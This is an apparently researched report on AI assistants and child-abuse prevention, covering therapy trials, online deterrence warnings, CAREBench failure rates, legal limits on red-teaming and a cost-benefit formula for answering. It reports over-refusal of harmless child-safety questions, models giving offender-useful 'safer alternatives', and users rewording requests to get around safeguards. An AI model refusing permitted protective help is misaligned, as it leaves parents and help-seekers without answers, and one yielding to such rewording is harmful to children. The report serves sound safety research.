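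Two of the men on degarelix were hospitalised with increased suicidal thoughts, and one of them had reported such thoughts before treatment. Tests on the whole group found no significant difference in depression or suicide risk, but the trial was small. Fifteen men in the degarelix group wanted another dose. Lowering testosterone does not always prevent abuse. One of the two men who abused a child during the Berlin follow-up was taking a different testosterone-lowering drug at the time.

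Fluoxetine, a common antidepressant, often reduces sexual desire and may be easier to live with than hormone treatment because its side effects are usually milder. The Swedish PARACHUTES trial compares three treatments over 14 weeks: an online information programme alone, the programme with fluoxetine, and the programme with online cognitive behavioural therapy. In their protocol, *A randomized controlled add-on trial of fluoxetine and cognitive behavioral therapy*, Adebahr, Görts Öberg and colleagues (2024) plan to include 111 men. The main outcome is a scale covering sexual behaviour, distress and impairment.

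Adebahr and colleagues published recruitment figures with the plan, but no treatment results. In the first 20 months, 146 men called the helpline and disclosed a sexual interest in minors, and 26 of them entered the trial. At that pace, filling every place would take about seven years. Men were most often excluded because they already took an antidepressant of the same type. The trial also excludes men with a moderate or high risk of directly abusing a child, so a good result would be weak evidence of how well the treatment works for the most dangerous patients. Participants know which treatment they are getting, which could influence their answers.

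### Programmes with other patients and other laws

The Berlin project does not accept people who are under investigation or on probation. A programme in Göttingen does, and it treats people whether or not they are attracted to children. Wild, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Prevention of Sexual Child Abuse*, say that most of its patients first got in touch after the police had searched their homes, and that many had been turned away elsewhere for that reason. An assistant that knows only the Berlin project, the best-known German programme, might send such a man there to be rejected again.

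Wild and colleagues compared questionnaires that 25 men completed before and after treatment. Twenty-two of the men were involved with the justice system, and 22 did not meet the criteria for pedophilia. After treatment, the men reported less distress and fewer beliefs that excuse abuse, and they rated their own risk of offending as lower. CSAM use also fell among the ten men with data on it. The men's quality of life and their confidence that they could permanently control their urges did not improve significantly.

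Nineteen men reported on later offences, over an average of 2.4 years. Six admitted new CSAM offences and none admitted abusing a child. The zero is weak evidence of a low rate, because even if 15% of such men went on to abuse a child, a group of 19 would include none of them about one time in twenty. There was also no control group, and a man whose home the police have just searched has reasons unrelated to therapy to change, or to claim he has.

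Canada's Talking for Change receives referrals even though it is not anonymous and every province requires professionals to report suspected child abuse, including when a child is only at risk. Stephens and colleagues found that 162 people were referred between August 2021 and September 2024, or about one a week, and that the number rose each year.

Clients have 12 to 16 sessions, mostly by video, on subjects such as managing arousal, regulating emotions and handling risky situations. Forty clients took part in the evaluation. Many had used CSAM, and mental health problems were common. In interviews, clients valued the group for its acceptance and accountability, but some said a single programme did not suit everyone.

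The study shows that a service can recruit clients in places with mandatory reporting. It was not designed to test whether the therapy prevents offences, and it can't show how many people stayed away because of the law. An assistant can tell someone who lives in such a place that he may still find a specialist service, but that he should ask what its therapists have to report before he gives them details.

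### Why proof is hard to get

Direct abuse is rare enough in these studies that a trial would need to be very large. Suppose that 8% of untreated men would abuse a child during a study, which is close to the rate among previous abusers in the Berlin follow-up, and that treatment halves this to 4%. A standard formula gives the number of men needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

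n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share who offend without treatment and p₂ is the share who offend with it. A trial would need about 550 men in each group, before allowing for dropouts. Prevent It had 80 in each group and the degarelix trial had 26.

Using criminal records makes the problem worse. The Berlin team's reply to König cites a German study of people convicted of CSAM offences. Within six years, records showed child sexual abuse by only 1.1% of them. A trial would need about 4,200 people in each group to detect a treatment effect that halved that rate. Records also miss most offences. In the 2015 Dunkelfeld study, they showed no new offences, although the men reported many.

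People can lie in self-reports. One of the two men who abused a child during the Berlin follow-up had joined an aftercare group without telling its leaders that he was on probation for child sexual abuse. Anonymity probably makes people more honest, but it also prevents anyone from checking what they say. *@myTabu* (Fromberger, Schröder and colleagues, 2021) is the protocol for a German trial of an online programme for convicted people under supervision. The trial counts officially recorded reoffences, so its results will be easier to verify, but they may not apply to people whom the police have never identified.

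Studies of volunteers are also hard to interpret. People often ask for help when things are at their worst, and some would improve anyway. Nine of the men in the Berlin follow-up had entered treatment shortly after abusing a child. Such a man may behave better for a while because he is frightened, and researchers without a control group would credit the therapy. People who drop out may also do worse than those who stay, so counting only those who finish can make a programme look more effective than it is.

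Offences are hard to count, so researchers often measure risk factors instead. This makes sense only if a lower risk score means fewer offences, and experts disagree about that. Stephens and colleagues count beliefs that excuse abuse among the well-supported risk factors. König cites research on prosecuted offenders that found no link between reoffending and several factors the Berlin therapy targets, including these beliefs. In the 2015 study, the men who kept abusing children had similar psychological scores after treatment to those who stopped, although only five men kept abusing. Landgren and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked their score against actual abuse.

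### What an assistant can tell a help-seeker

An assistant can truthfully say that treatment exists and that some people report feeling less alone and more in control afterwards. It should not say treatment is proven to prevent abuse or will remove attraction to children. Saying that treatment doesn't work would be just as wrong, because most studies were too small to detect a moderate benefit.

An assistant might tell the troubled adult: "There are therapists and programmes for people in your situation. Some people who take part say it helps them feel less alone and more in control. Researchers don't yet know how much treatment lowers the risk of abuse, and I can't promise it will work for you, but you don't have to wait for a crisis to try it." There is less evidence for people like him, who have not offended, than for people who have. In the 2015 Dunkelfeld study, the men who had never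 offended showed no significant change on the risk measures. This could mean therapy did little for them, or that they had less to change.

The assistant can tell a man who wants to stop viewing CSAM that, in a randomized trial, an online course reduced viewing time slightly more than a placebo course did. If he asks about relapse, the assistant should tell him that most men in the Berlin follow-up went back to CSAM, but also that many of them used less severe material than before and that the researchers recommend continuing care after treatment ends. Without that context, he could take the relapse figure as proof that stopping is impossible, or as an excuse not to try.

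If he says he feels close to losing control, suggesting a year of group therapy with a waiting list is not enough. Besides any immediate steps to keep children safe, the assistant can tell him that doctors can prescribe medicines that reduce sexual drive, and that one of them lowered risk scores within two weeks in a small trial. He would need a doctor to weigh the side effects, and he should tell the doctor about any suicidal thoughts before starting.

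## Do online warnings and chatbots turn people away from offending?

Treatment can only help people who come forward, and many people with a sexual interest in children tell nobody. An online warning can reach some of them at the moment they look for CSAM. Warnings lead some people to stop searching on the site where they see them. Nobody knows how many then search elsewhere, and very few contact a helpline.

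### How a warning works

A deterrence message is a warning that a website or app shows to someone who appears to be looking for CSAM, usually with a link to confidential help. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the British charity that runs the Stop It Now helpline, put its first warnings on Google and Bing in 2013. Smith (2024), in *Chatbots and warning messages*, describes how a later version works on the pornography site Pornhub:

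1. A user types a search, and the site checks it against a list of banned terms. The Internet Watch Foundation's *rethink chatbot evaluation* puts the list at more than 28,000 terms in several languages.
2. If the search matches, the user sees a warning page instead of videos. It explains that the site bans the term because of its association with sexual images of children.
3. The warning gives reasons to stop. The charity tries to include four points: viewing these images is a crime, it harms children, it has consequences for the viewer and his family, and anonymous help is available.
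4. A link leads to Stop It Now, where the user can phone, email, chat with an adviser or work through self-help material alone.

On the British version of Pornhub, a chatbot called reThink also opens in the corner of the warning page. It looks like the customer service chat on a shopping site. Users can click buttons or type, but every reply comes from a script written by the charity's clinicians and psychologists. The chatbot can direct people to a suicide helpline or urgent mental health care.

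According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, the idea comes from situational crime prevention. On this theory, a crime depends on the situation as well as the person, and even people who normally obey the law may offend when it is easy and seems safe. A warning makes offending seem less safe. Smith points out that some people who search for CSAM have a long-standing sexual interest in children, while others are curious, testing limits or acting rashly while aroused. She expects a warning alone to deter many of those who are curious or impulsive.

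### The reThink trial on Pornhub

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation tested the chatbot from March 2022 to August 2023 with the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove CSAM from the internet, and Aylo, which owns Pornhub. Researchers at the University of Tasmania evaluated the results. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, report that the warning and chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times, though another count gives 2.2 million. Pornhub had been showing the warning without the chatbot since February 2021.

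The share of searches on Pornhub UK that triggered a warning fell significantly between July 2021 and the end of the trial. The partners switched the chatbot off for four weeks in July 2023, so the evaluators also compared July across three years.

| Month | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
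| July 2023 | Warning only, for most of the month | 0.088% |

The share fell by about a fifth in the first year and then rose by about 9% when the chatbot was off, but it was still lower than in July 2021. All three differences were statistically significant.

The best-known result is that, of the 2.18 million browsing sessions that triggered a warning over one year, almost 82% triggered only one. Nearly 400,000 sessions triggered more, and in about 5,600 of those, the warnings seemed to make no difference to what the person searched for.

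Far fewer people asked for help:

- The chatbot received 1,656 requests for more information about Stop It Now.
- It sent 490 visits directly to the Stop It Now website.
- Forty-six people who had apparently seen the chatbot or warning made at least 68 calls or chats to the helpline.

That is roughly one request for every 1,700 times the chatbot appeared, and one helpline contact for every 41,000. The true share of people who sought help is probably higher, because many people saw the warning more than once and some may have called later without mentioning it. But some of the 46 said they had seen a warning on Facebook or 4chan, which were not part of the trial. The helpline became busier during the trial, but it had already been getting busier every year.

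Requests for information also fell over time, and faster than the number of sessions that triggered the chatbot. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that repeat users may have become used to the message. The helpline's opening hours probably limited requests too, because people used the chatbot most at around 10 pm, when the helpline was closed.

### Did people stop, or go somewhere else?

The trial had no control group. Aylo's data began in July 2021, five months after the first warnings, so nobody can compare searches before and after the warning appeared. Aylo showed the warning on every version of Pornhub but the chatbot only in the UK, so another country could have served as a comparison for the chatbot. However, the evaluation used only British data.

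The four weeks without the chatbot are the best evidence that it had an effect of its own. If searches had been declining for other reasons, there should have been fewer in July 2023 than in July 2022, but there were more. However, the partners had also changed the wording of the warning in May and June 2023, so the chatbot was not the only difference. After they switched the chatbot back on, the share of searches that triggered a warning did not differ significantly from the period before the chatbot existed. That last stage lasted only about four weeks, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

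The 82% figure is also weaker than it sounds. It is a share of sessions, which Pornhub tracks with a cookie (a small file in the browser). The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's press release instead describes it as the share of users who did not appear to search for such images again. Someone who searches once in each of five private browsing windows counts as five sessions that stopped after one warning. Even without a warning, some people would have searched only once, because they were curious or had typed something by mistake, and the trial can't show how many.

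People could also have moved to other sites. Pornhub returns no results for banned searches, so a person who wants CSAM soon learns not to search there, whether or not the warning affects him. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that some people who seemed to stop may have gone elsewhere, as does Smith, who adds that many users stayed on Pornhub and watched videos after the warning. But someone can watch legal pornography there and still look for CSAM on another site.

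Interviews with people who kept offending are less encouraging. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants said they had never come across an online deterrence message. Those who had seen one closed the page, clicked back or ignored it. One said, "I carried on." But the participants had gone on to be arrested, and anyone stopped early by a warning would be unlikely to appear in such a study, so the interviews show that warnings fail with some people but not how often.

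### Randomized experiments with a fake website

Jeremy Prichard, a criminologist who also worked on the reThink evaluation, has run experiments that do have control groups. His team built a working fitness website, GetFit, and advertised it on social media to young Australian men. The site carried fake advertisements for pornography sites. A computer randomly sent people who clicked on one either straight to the fake site's landing page or to a full-screen warning first. The researchers then recorded who tried to enter the site. The "enter" button led only to a maintenance notice, and the visitors did not know they were in an experiment.

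In the first experiment, the researchers advertised "barely legal" pornography, which is legal and shows adults who look younger. They used it instead of CSAM for legal and ethical reasons. One group read that viewing the material "may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest".

*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) describes the second, in which the fake site offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The warning stated that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One version added a short animation of a man uploading an image and being arrested.

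Another experiment, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, again focused on "barely legal" pornography and compared a deterrent warning with therapeutic ones.

| Fake site | Message | People | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" pornography | None | 100 | 73% |
| | Possible arrest | 99 | 48% |
| Free pornography for an uploaded image | None | 102 | 60% |
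| | Crime warning, text only | 177 | 43% |
| | Crime warning with animation | 249 | 38% |
| "Barely legal" pornography, with therapeutic messages | None | 100 | About 75% |
| | Deterrent or therapeutic warning (three groups) | 374 | 35 to 47% |

These differences are large. In the first experiment, the gap between 73% and 48% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 38 percentage points. But the extra benefit of the animation is small enough to be due to chance. The therapeutic result matters most for AI assistants, because it suggests that a message about getting help can deter people as effectively as a threat, and so a company can deter users while treating them decently.

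Random assignment rules out the general trends that complicate the reThink results, but the experiments have other limits. The men had clicked on an advertisement for something else, and many may have been only mildly interested. People determined to find CSAM could be much harder to deter. The experiments measured one click on one site. The researchers could not see where people went next, and they knew almost nothing about the participants beyond the audience they had paid to reach.

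Some of the effect may have come from the interruption itself, since people in the warning groups had to get past an extra screen and the control groups did not. A blank page with a "continue" button might also have turned some visitors away, but the experiments didn't test one. This matters little to website operators, because interrupting visitors is part of their aim, but it makes it harder to know whether the words changed people's minds.

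CrimeSolutions reviewed the first two experiments and rated the warnings "Effective", which implies that they are likely to achieve their goal. It defines that goal as deterring people from accessing sexual material involving children. The experiments support only the narrower claim that a warning makes some young men less likely to enter a site that resembles an illegal one.

*Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* reports a randomized trial of warnings about grooming, sent to users of an online platform whom a risk assessment system had selected. The researchers conclude that the messages reduced risks related to sexual abuse for female users. They do not conclude the same for male users, so the trial adds little evidence that warnings stop likely offenders.

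### OpenAI's warnings in ChatGPT

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced deterrence messages for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes them as interventions that "interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) summarizes what happens when someone tries to find abusive material:

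- The user sees a warning that explains the consequences and directs him to help.
- OpenAI removes the conversation.
- OpenAI pauses his access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available.
- Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to the closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

OpenAI took advice from Protect Children, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania and Caoilte Ó Ciardha of the University of Kent. These are sensible people to ask, but Scanlan evaluated reThink and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation helped to run it, so advice from those two draws on the same small body of evidence and isn't independent support for it.

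No published trial has tested the effect of suspending a person's access to a service for a day. Nobody in the reThink trial or Prichard's experiments lost access for that long, and people on Pornhub could carry on browsing as soon as they had seen the warning. A day's suspension might work better than a warning alone, because it gives people time to calm down and Smith reports that they take in these messages more readily when they are not aroused. But they might also go straight to another chatbot.

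The ChatGPT warnings also have no known evaluation or published error rate. On the same day, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document on how a model works and how well it performs, for a new tool that detects CSAM in images. Its evaluation covers only that tool. In early results from fal, one of the companies that tested the tool, reviewers confirmed 72% of the tool's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. These results don't show how often OpenAI's systems misread a written message.

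Even a low error rate could produce many mistaken warnings, because most people who raise the subject may have good reasons. Suppose 1,000 people ask ChatGPT for CSAM and 20,000 others ask about child abuse for legitimate purposes. If the system catches 95% of the first group and wrongly flags 1% of the second, it issues 950 correct warnings and 200 mistaken ones, so about one warning in six is mistaken. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company should publish the share of its warnings that are wrong as well as the share of bad requests it catches.

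### What a mistaken warning costs

In the reThink trial, several callers to Stop It Now panicked after a single warning, believing that they were on a watch list or would go to jail. Smith describes a married father, "Alex", who rang the helpline twice in 2022 and said that he had only been looking for legal pornography about sexual domination. Days after the warning, he was still so anxious that he was sleeping and eating badly. An adviser reassured him by explaining that search terms which imply a lack of consent can also trigger the warning. Smith presents the case as a success, and in some ways it was, because Alex got advice and decided to tell his wife. But he also spent days in fear over a search that, by his own account, had nothing to do with children.

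The effect could be worse for someone seeking help. The man in the earlier example keeps looking at CSAM and wants to stop. If a system treats his message as an attempt to find more, he loses the conversation in which he has just admitted this, possibly for the first time, and can't start another until the next day. The link to specialist support reduces this harm a great deal, and some people would find it the most useful thing on the screen. Others would see a threat of punishment in reply to a request for help and might not click on anything.

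For a content moderator, the harm is mostly practical. She would lose a half-written policy and a day's use of the tool she was writing it with. Because she works with this subject every day, she is also more likely than most people to trigger more warnings. She could then face the penalties for repeated violations, even though her job is to protect children.

The wording of a warning can reduce the harm it does to innocent people who see it. Researchers developing Salus, an app that blocks CSAM on a person's own device, asked people what its block message should say. *Adopting a user-centred design approach for the development of on-device technology* reports that eleven interviewees preferred a neutral notice such as "content blocked", and twelve wanted one that directs users to support. Either would be easier on an innocent person than an accusation. Some participants also wanted to be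 able to change the message so that they would not become numb to it.

### From a search to a request for help

All of this evidence is about people who were trying to reach sexual material. The troubled adult in the earlier example has asked where to find help, so there is no search to interrupt, and he doesn't need a warning to persuade him that help is worthwhile. The results on Pornhub and GetFit are therefore a reason to interrupt requests for CSAM, but not his request. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seem to recognize the difference, since they jointly commissioned separate guidance on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses abuse, according to Newsroom America.

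The closest thing to evidence about such conversations comes from the minority of reThink users who typed messages instead of clicking buttons. Scanlan and colleagues could examine only 132 conversations, about a tenth of those of interest. About half of the typed exchanges they read went wrong in some way. Many of these users were angry that the site had blocked their search, and some were joking. But one asked why he or she liked young girls, which is similar to what a help-seeker might ask an AI assistant. A chatbot with a fixed script could do little more than refer the user to the helpline.

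Scanlan and colleagues recommend a more adaptable chatbot that can show empathy without trying to act as a therapist, and that can pass the user directly to a human adviser. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation says in *Chatbot* that it is considering an upgrade based on generative AI, hoping that better replies would lead more people to seek help. A general assistant can already respond to what a person has written, including at 10 pm, when the helpline is closed. No trial has yet measured whether people who have that conversation are more likely to call the helpline the next morning.

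## How could an answer be misused, and how much should that count?

A person who wants to abuse a child can also ask an AI assistant how to prevent child abuse, and a reply can do harm even when the person asking means well. For most prevention questions the risk is small, because public leaflets already give much the same information, but an assistant should refuse some requests no matter who sends them.

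### Four dangers

An answer might help an offender, such as by making it easier to gain access to a child or avoid detection. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that since 2015 it has been an offence in the UK just to have an item that contains "advice or guidance about abusing children sexually". The parent's question about warning signs raises the danger of helping an offender slightly, because describing what grooming looks like also gives some idea of how it works. The moderator's question raises it too, since an offender could use detailed rules for reviewers to learn what the reviewers look for.

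An assistant might also produce sexualized content about minors. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users try to make the company's models generate CSAM, write sexual stories about minors or describe abusive images. AI-generated images often show real children, according to the British factsheet, and offenders use them for grooming and blackmail. The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with about 13 the year before. Prevention questions almost never call for sexualized content. The closest case is a moderator who wants realistic examples of banned messages, and an assistant can describe the types of message instead.

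A reply might excuse or normalize abuse, and this risk is greatest when answering people who are seeking help. According to the factsheet, online forums for offenders reinforce stories that make abuse seem legitimate. An assistant could do the same on a smaller scale by agreeing with a user's excuses.

Finally, an assistant might fail to notice a child at risk. The partner who found images on her husband's laptop may have children at home, and a user who asks whether a coach's secret is normal may be a child. General safety tests can easily miss such failures because, as *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) points out, they are largely designed around adult users. Refusing to answer does not reduce this risk and often increases it, because the conversation ends before the assistant can ask whether anyone is in danger.

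### What CAREBench found

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle risks that come before explicit harm. It has 500 prompts in twelve categories. In four of these, the user is a child, who may, for instance, have become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. In the other eight, someone wants to use the model against a child, for example through grooming, impersonation, surveillance or sexual blackmail. The user states a harmful aim openly in some prompts and gives an innocent-sounding reason in others. None of the prompts contains a request for explicit sexual content.

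Language models wrote the prompts, and a clinical psychologist and a child-protection practitioner each reviewed the prompts in their own field. Three AI models graded every reply from 1 (safe or educational) to 5 (illegal, or directly useful for harming a child). A weighted average of 1.7 or more counted as a failure.

Safety tests still find cases where a harmless framing gets a model to give unsuitable information. Of the seven models tested, Claude Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate, at 2.3%, and GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 58.0%. Grok 4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2 each failed on more than 30% of the prompts. GPT-5.5 did clearly better than GPT-5.4 overall but still failed on 47% of the prompts about online grooming and exploitation. Even Fable 5 failed on 26% of the prompts in which a child used the model in place of a therapist.

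These percentages count failures without measuring how serious they were. The threshold is low, so a mildly unsuitable reply fails along with one that would help an offender. The grading is also uncertain. When a second parent judged 30 of the same cases, the two parents agreed 78% of the time, and the AI graders agreed with parents about as often as parents agreed with each other. One grader, Claude Opus 4.6, carried 70% of the weight and was also among the models tested. It comes from the same company as Fable 5, so it may have favoured replies that resemble its own, but that probably doesn't explain a gap as wide as the one between 2% and 58%.

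CAREBench also gives no credit for answering a harmless question, because a responsible model should decline or redirect every prompt in it. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues graded an imaginary model that refused everything, and it passed 99.9% of the time, though it would give the worried parent no help. Anyone reading a good CAREBench score therefore also needs to know how often the model refuses people like her.

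### Legal limits on testing

CAREBench leaves out CSAM, and other testers have good legal reason to do the same. In red teaming, developers attack their own system as a hostile user would to find its weaknesses. Doing this with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, is illegal in the United States, according to OpenAI. Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that no federal law protects companies or researchers who test whether a model can produce it. Arkansas has an exception for testers, but it does not protect them from federal prosecution. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, told Mithani that Thorn would do more testing itself if it were clear which parts were legally risky.

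*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and Wölfel, 2026) concludes that, under German law, the developers and researchers responsible for a model may also face criminal consequences when someone uses it to generate CSAM.

The UK is trying to solve the problem by authorizing testers. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets a minister create a legal defence for people the government has authorized to test AI systems. That power came into force on 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence until the minister makes the regulations. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

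The British defence can cover text as well as images. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote as a Home Office minister that the government had widened its plan to include tests of whether a model gives advice on grooming. Such advice would be the worst reply to a prevention question. Without a defence, a British researcher who gets such advice from a model and keeps it as evidence could be at legal risk.

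An offender could claim to be testing, which is a reason not to exempt everyone who makes that claim. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, suggested to Mithani that a US exemption could cover only a company's employees and contractors. In *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), OpenAI asks American lawmakers to protect good-faith safety research, but not negligent or reckless conduct.

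Developers test with lawful substitutes. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), from an industry group, acknowledges that legal limits reduce what these tests can reveal. It also warns against comparing raw counts of failures, because 500 harmful replies in 1,000 attempts is a far higher failure rate than 500 in 10 million. A company that reports more failures than its rivals may just have tested more thoroughly.

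### A formula for deciding whether to answer

Suppose an assistant has to choose between answering a question for everyone who asks it and refusing everyone. Answering is better when:

(1 − p)b > p × u × h

The letters stand for four quantities:

- p is the share of askers who would misuse the answer.
- b is the average benefit of the answer to each of the other askers.
- u is the chance of harm that the answer adds for each person who would misuse it, beyond what public prevention leaflets already give them.
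- h is the size of that harm.

The left side is the expected benefit per asker and the right side is the expected harm. One common mistake is to object that an abuser might read the answer, which shows only that p is above zero. Another is to assume that u is zero because the information is already public. An assistant can combine scattered facts and fit them to one person's situation, which a leaflet can't do.

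If 1 in 1,000 people who ask the parent's question about warning signs would misuse the answer (an invented figure), then answering 1,000 people gives 999 of them the benefit b and adds u × h of expected harm through the other one. Refusing is better only if u × h is more than 999 times b.

Now suppose that the abuse of a child is a million times as bad as one answer is good. If a list of warning signs raises the misuser's chance of abusing a child by 1 in 100,000, u × h is 10 times b, and the assistant should clearly answer. If a usable plan raises that chance by 1 in 100, u × h is 10,000 times b, and the assistant should refuse to give one. The share of bad askers is the same in both cases, so only the content of the answer makes the difference.

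The result also depends on p:

| Share who would misuse the answer | Refusing is better only if u × h is more than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 times b |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 times b |
| 1 in 100 | 99 times b |
| 1 in 10 | 9 times b |
| 1 in 2 | b |

The share of people who would misuse an answer can be much smaller than the share who have offended. Many people who ask where to get help to stop viewing CSAM have committed a crime, but a helpline number is almost useless for committing another. For that question u is close to zero, so the assistant should answer even if everyone who asks is an offender.

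### Can convenience outweigh harm to a child?

The formula adds up benefits across people, so enough small conveniences can outweigh the abuse of a child. Many people would reject that. Even if a million teachers each save ten minutes on a lesson plan, it seems wrong to say their saved time makes up for the abuse of one child.

One reply is to leave convenience out and compare harm to children with harm to children. Let q be the chance that an answer helps a well-meaning asker prevent abuse as serious as the abuse that a misuser might commit. Because h is then the same on both sides, it cancels, and answering is better when:

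(1 − p)q > p × u

With the same invented numbers, where p is 1 in 1,000 and u is 1 in 100,000, the answer would have to protect a child only about once in every 100 million times a well-meaning person received it. A clear list of warning signs could plausibly protect a child more often than that. On this version of the test, refusing is not automatically the cautious choice, because it may also leave a child unprotected.

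Some people will still object that helping an abuser is worse than failing to stop one, even when the harm to the child is equal. If they count harm that the assistant contributes to 1,000 times as heavily, the answer has to protect a child about once in every 100,000 times it is given. That is much stricter, and without real data nobody can say with confidence that an answer meets this requirement. But the same objection applies to leaflets that list warning signs, since offenders can read those too, and few people think schools and charities should stop publishing them.

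Nobody has measured q or u for an AI assistant's answers, so the formula can't settle a close case, but it can show which disagreement matters. For example, two people may agree that a question is mostly harmless but disagree about answering it because one thinks the answer would help an offender much more than a leaflet would.

### The share of bad askers is unknown and can change

No published figures show how many people who ask an assistant about grooming intend to misuse the answer. The share depends on how the question is worded and which service it is sent to. A question sent through a school's lesson-planning tool probably comes from a different mix of people than the same question sent to a chatbot that people can use anonymously.

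Later messages can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000 for the parent's question, and the user then asks how an adult could keep a child's parents from noticing. If people with bad intentions are 200 times as likely as others to send that second message (another invented number), p rises to about 1 in 6. Refusing is then better once u × h exceeds 5 times b, compared with 999 times before. OpenAI recommends that AI systems treat repeated probing, and gradual rewording meant to get around safeguards, as signs of an attempt to exploit a child.

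Rephrased or repeated questions can be innocent, however. A parent may rephrase hers because the first answer was vague, and a moderator may ask twenty questions in a row about the same kind of abuse. Assistants should give the most weight to whether the requests shift from protecting a child to getting around the people who protect her. CAREBench can't measure how well models detect this shift, because each of its tests is a single message.

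Stated purposes are weaker evidence, since anyone can claim to be a parent or a police officer. CAREBench instructed its graders to ignore such claims if a reply still contained something usable for harm. An assistant can still give them some weight, because a claim to be a social worker may make misuse less likely and show which details would help. But a harmful script is just as useful to someone who lied, so leaving dangerous details out of an answer is safer than trying to guess who should get them.

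### Partial answers

A safe completion is an answer that gives as much help as is safe, so the assistant doesn't have to choose between complying fully and refusing. In the formula, the goal is to lower u while keeping most of b. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to do this. The training rewarded helpful replies and penalized unsafe ones in proportion to how severe the harm could be. Compared with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, GPT-5 was safer and much more helpful on questions with both good and bad uses. Its failures were also less severe.

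Suppose that a partial answer keeps 90% of the benefit but adds only a tenth of the risk, and that p is again 1 in 1,000. These numbers are also invented, and u and b here refer to the full answer:

| u × h of the full answer | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 111 times b | Full answer |
| Between 111 and 8,991 times b | Partial answer |
| More than 8,991 times b | Refusal |

In the earlier example, u × h for the list of warning signs was only 10 times b, so the parent should get a full answer. Leaving things out would do more harm to the 999 well-meaning askers than it would prevent. If the moderator asks for detailed examples of how offenders write to children, a partial answer is better. The assistant can explain what reviewers should look for and how to rank the severity of messages, without writing messages that an offender could send.

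Partial answers can be riskier than they seem. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test that varies the intent behind otherwise similar requests, found that models sometimes gave unsafe answers even in abstract terms, and that small changes in wording could change the kind of response a model gave. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues also found replies that declined a request and then offered a "safer alternative" that was still useful to an offender. Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures were like this. A reply that begins with a refusal can therefore be more dangerous than a direct answer to a harmless question, so testers need to judge the whole reply.

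### What to refuse whoever asks

The formula treats harm as something a misuser might do later, so it does not fit sexualized content about minors. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt, in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, argue that CSAM does harm as soon as someone creates it, whereas other synthetic content does harm only when people share it. Every successful request for CSAM therefore causes harm, whatever the values of p and u. Even if every asker had good intentions, answering would be justified only if the content's benefit outweighed the harm of creating it, and nobody needs new CSAM to protect a child.

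That argument is strongest for images, especially those that show a real child. The harm from a written story about an invented child is less direct and more open to dispute, so the case for refusing sexualized stories depends more on the risk that they normalize abuse and on their lack of value for prevention. An assistant can still discuss abuse in fiction or help a survivor write about her own childhood, because neither requires sexualized descriptions of a child.

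An assistant should also refuse to give usable instructions for abusing a child, however small the share of askers who mean harm. Such instructions could do severe harm and have almost no benefit for well-meaning askers. A parent needs to recognize grooming, and a therapist needs to understand a patient's past behaviour, but neither needs a plan that someone could follow. A police investigator might have a legitimate use for such material, but can get it from colleagues and specialist training.

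A fixed rule, like those developers set for such content, also protects against errors in estimating p. A patient user can invent a profession, a research project or a child in danger, and each story may make misuse seem a little less likely. If the assistant re-estimated p after every message, someone might eventually persuade it to answer.

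## How is over-refusal measured, and how do current assistants score?

Anthropic's recent models seldom refuse harmless questions about child safety outright. In the company's own tests on Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused about 1 in 600 such questions, and Sonnet 5 refused about 1 in 74. These rates count only outright refusals of questions that Anthropic chose, and they don't measure how often someone seeking help gets a useful answer.

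### How a test works

A test of over-refusal needs two sets of prompts on the same subject.

1. Specialists write benign prompts, which touch a sensitive subject and deserve an answer, and harmful prompts, which a model should refuse or redirect. The parent's question about warning signs might sit beside a request for help in deceiving a child's parents.
2. The testers send every prompt to the model and save the replies. They may repeat this in several languages or with different system prompts.
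3. A judge labels each reply. The judge can be a person, another language model, or a simple program that looks for stock phrases of refusal.
4. The testers report the over-refusal rate, which is the share of benign prompts the model declined, and the harmless response rate, which is the share of harmful prompts to which its response did not assist the harm.

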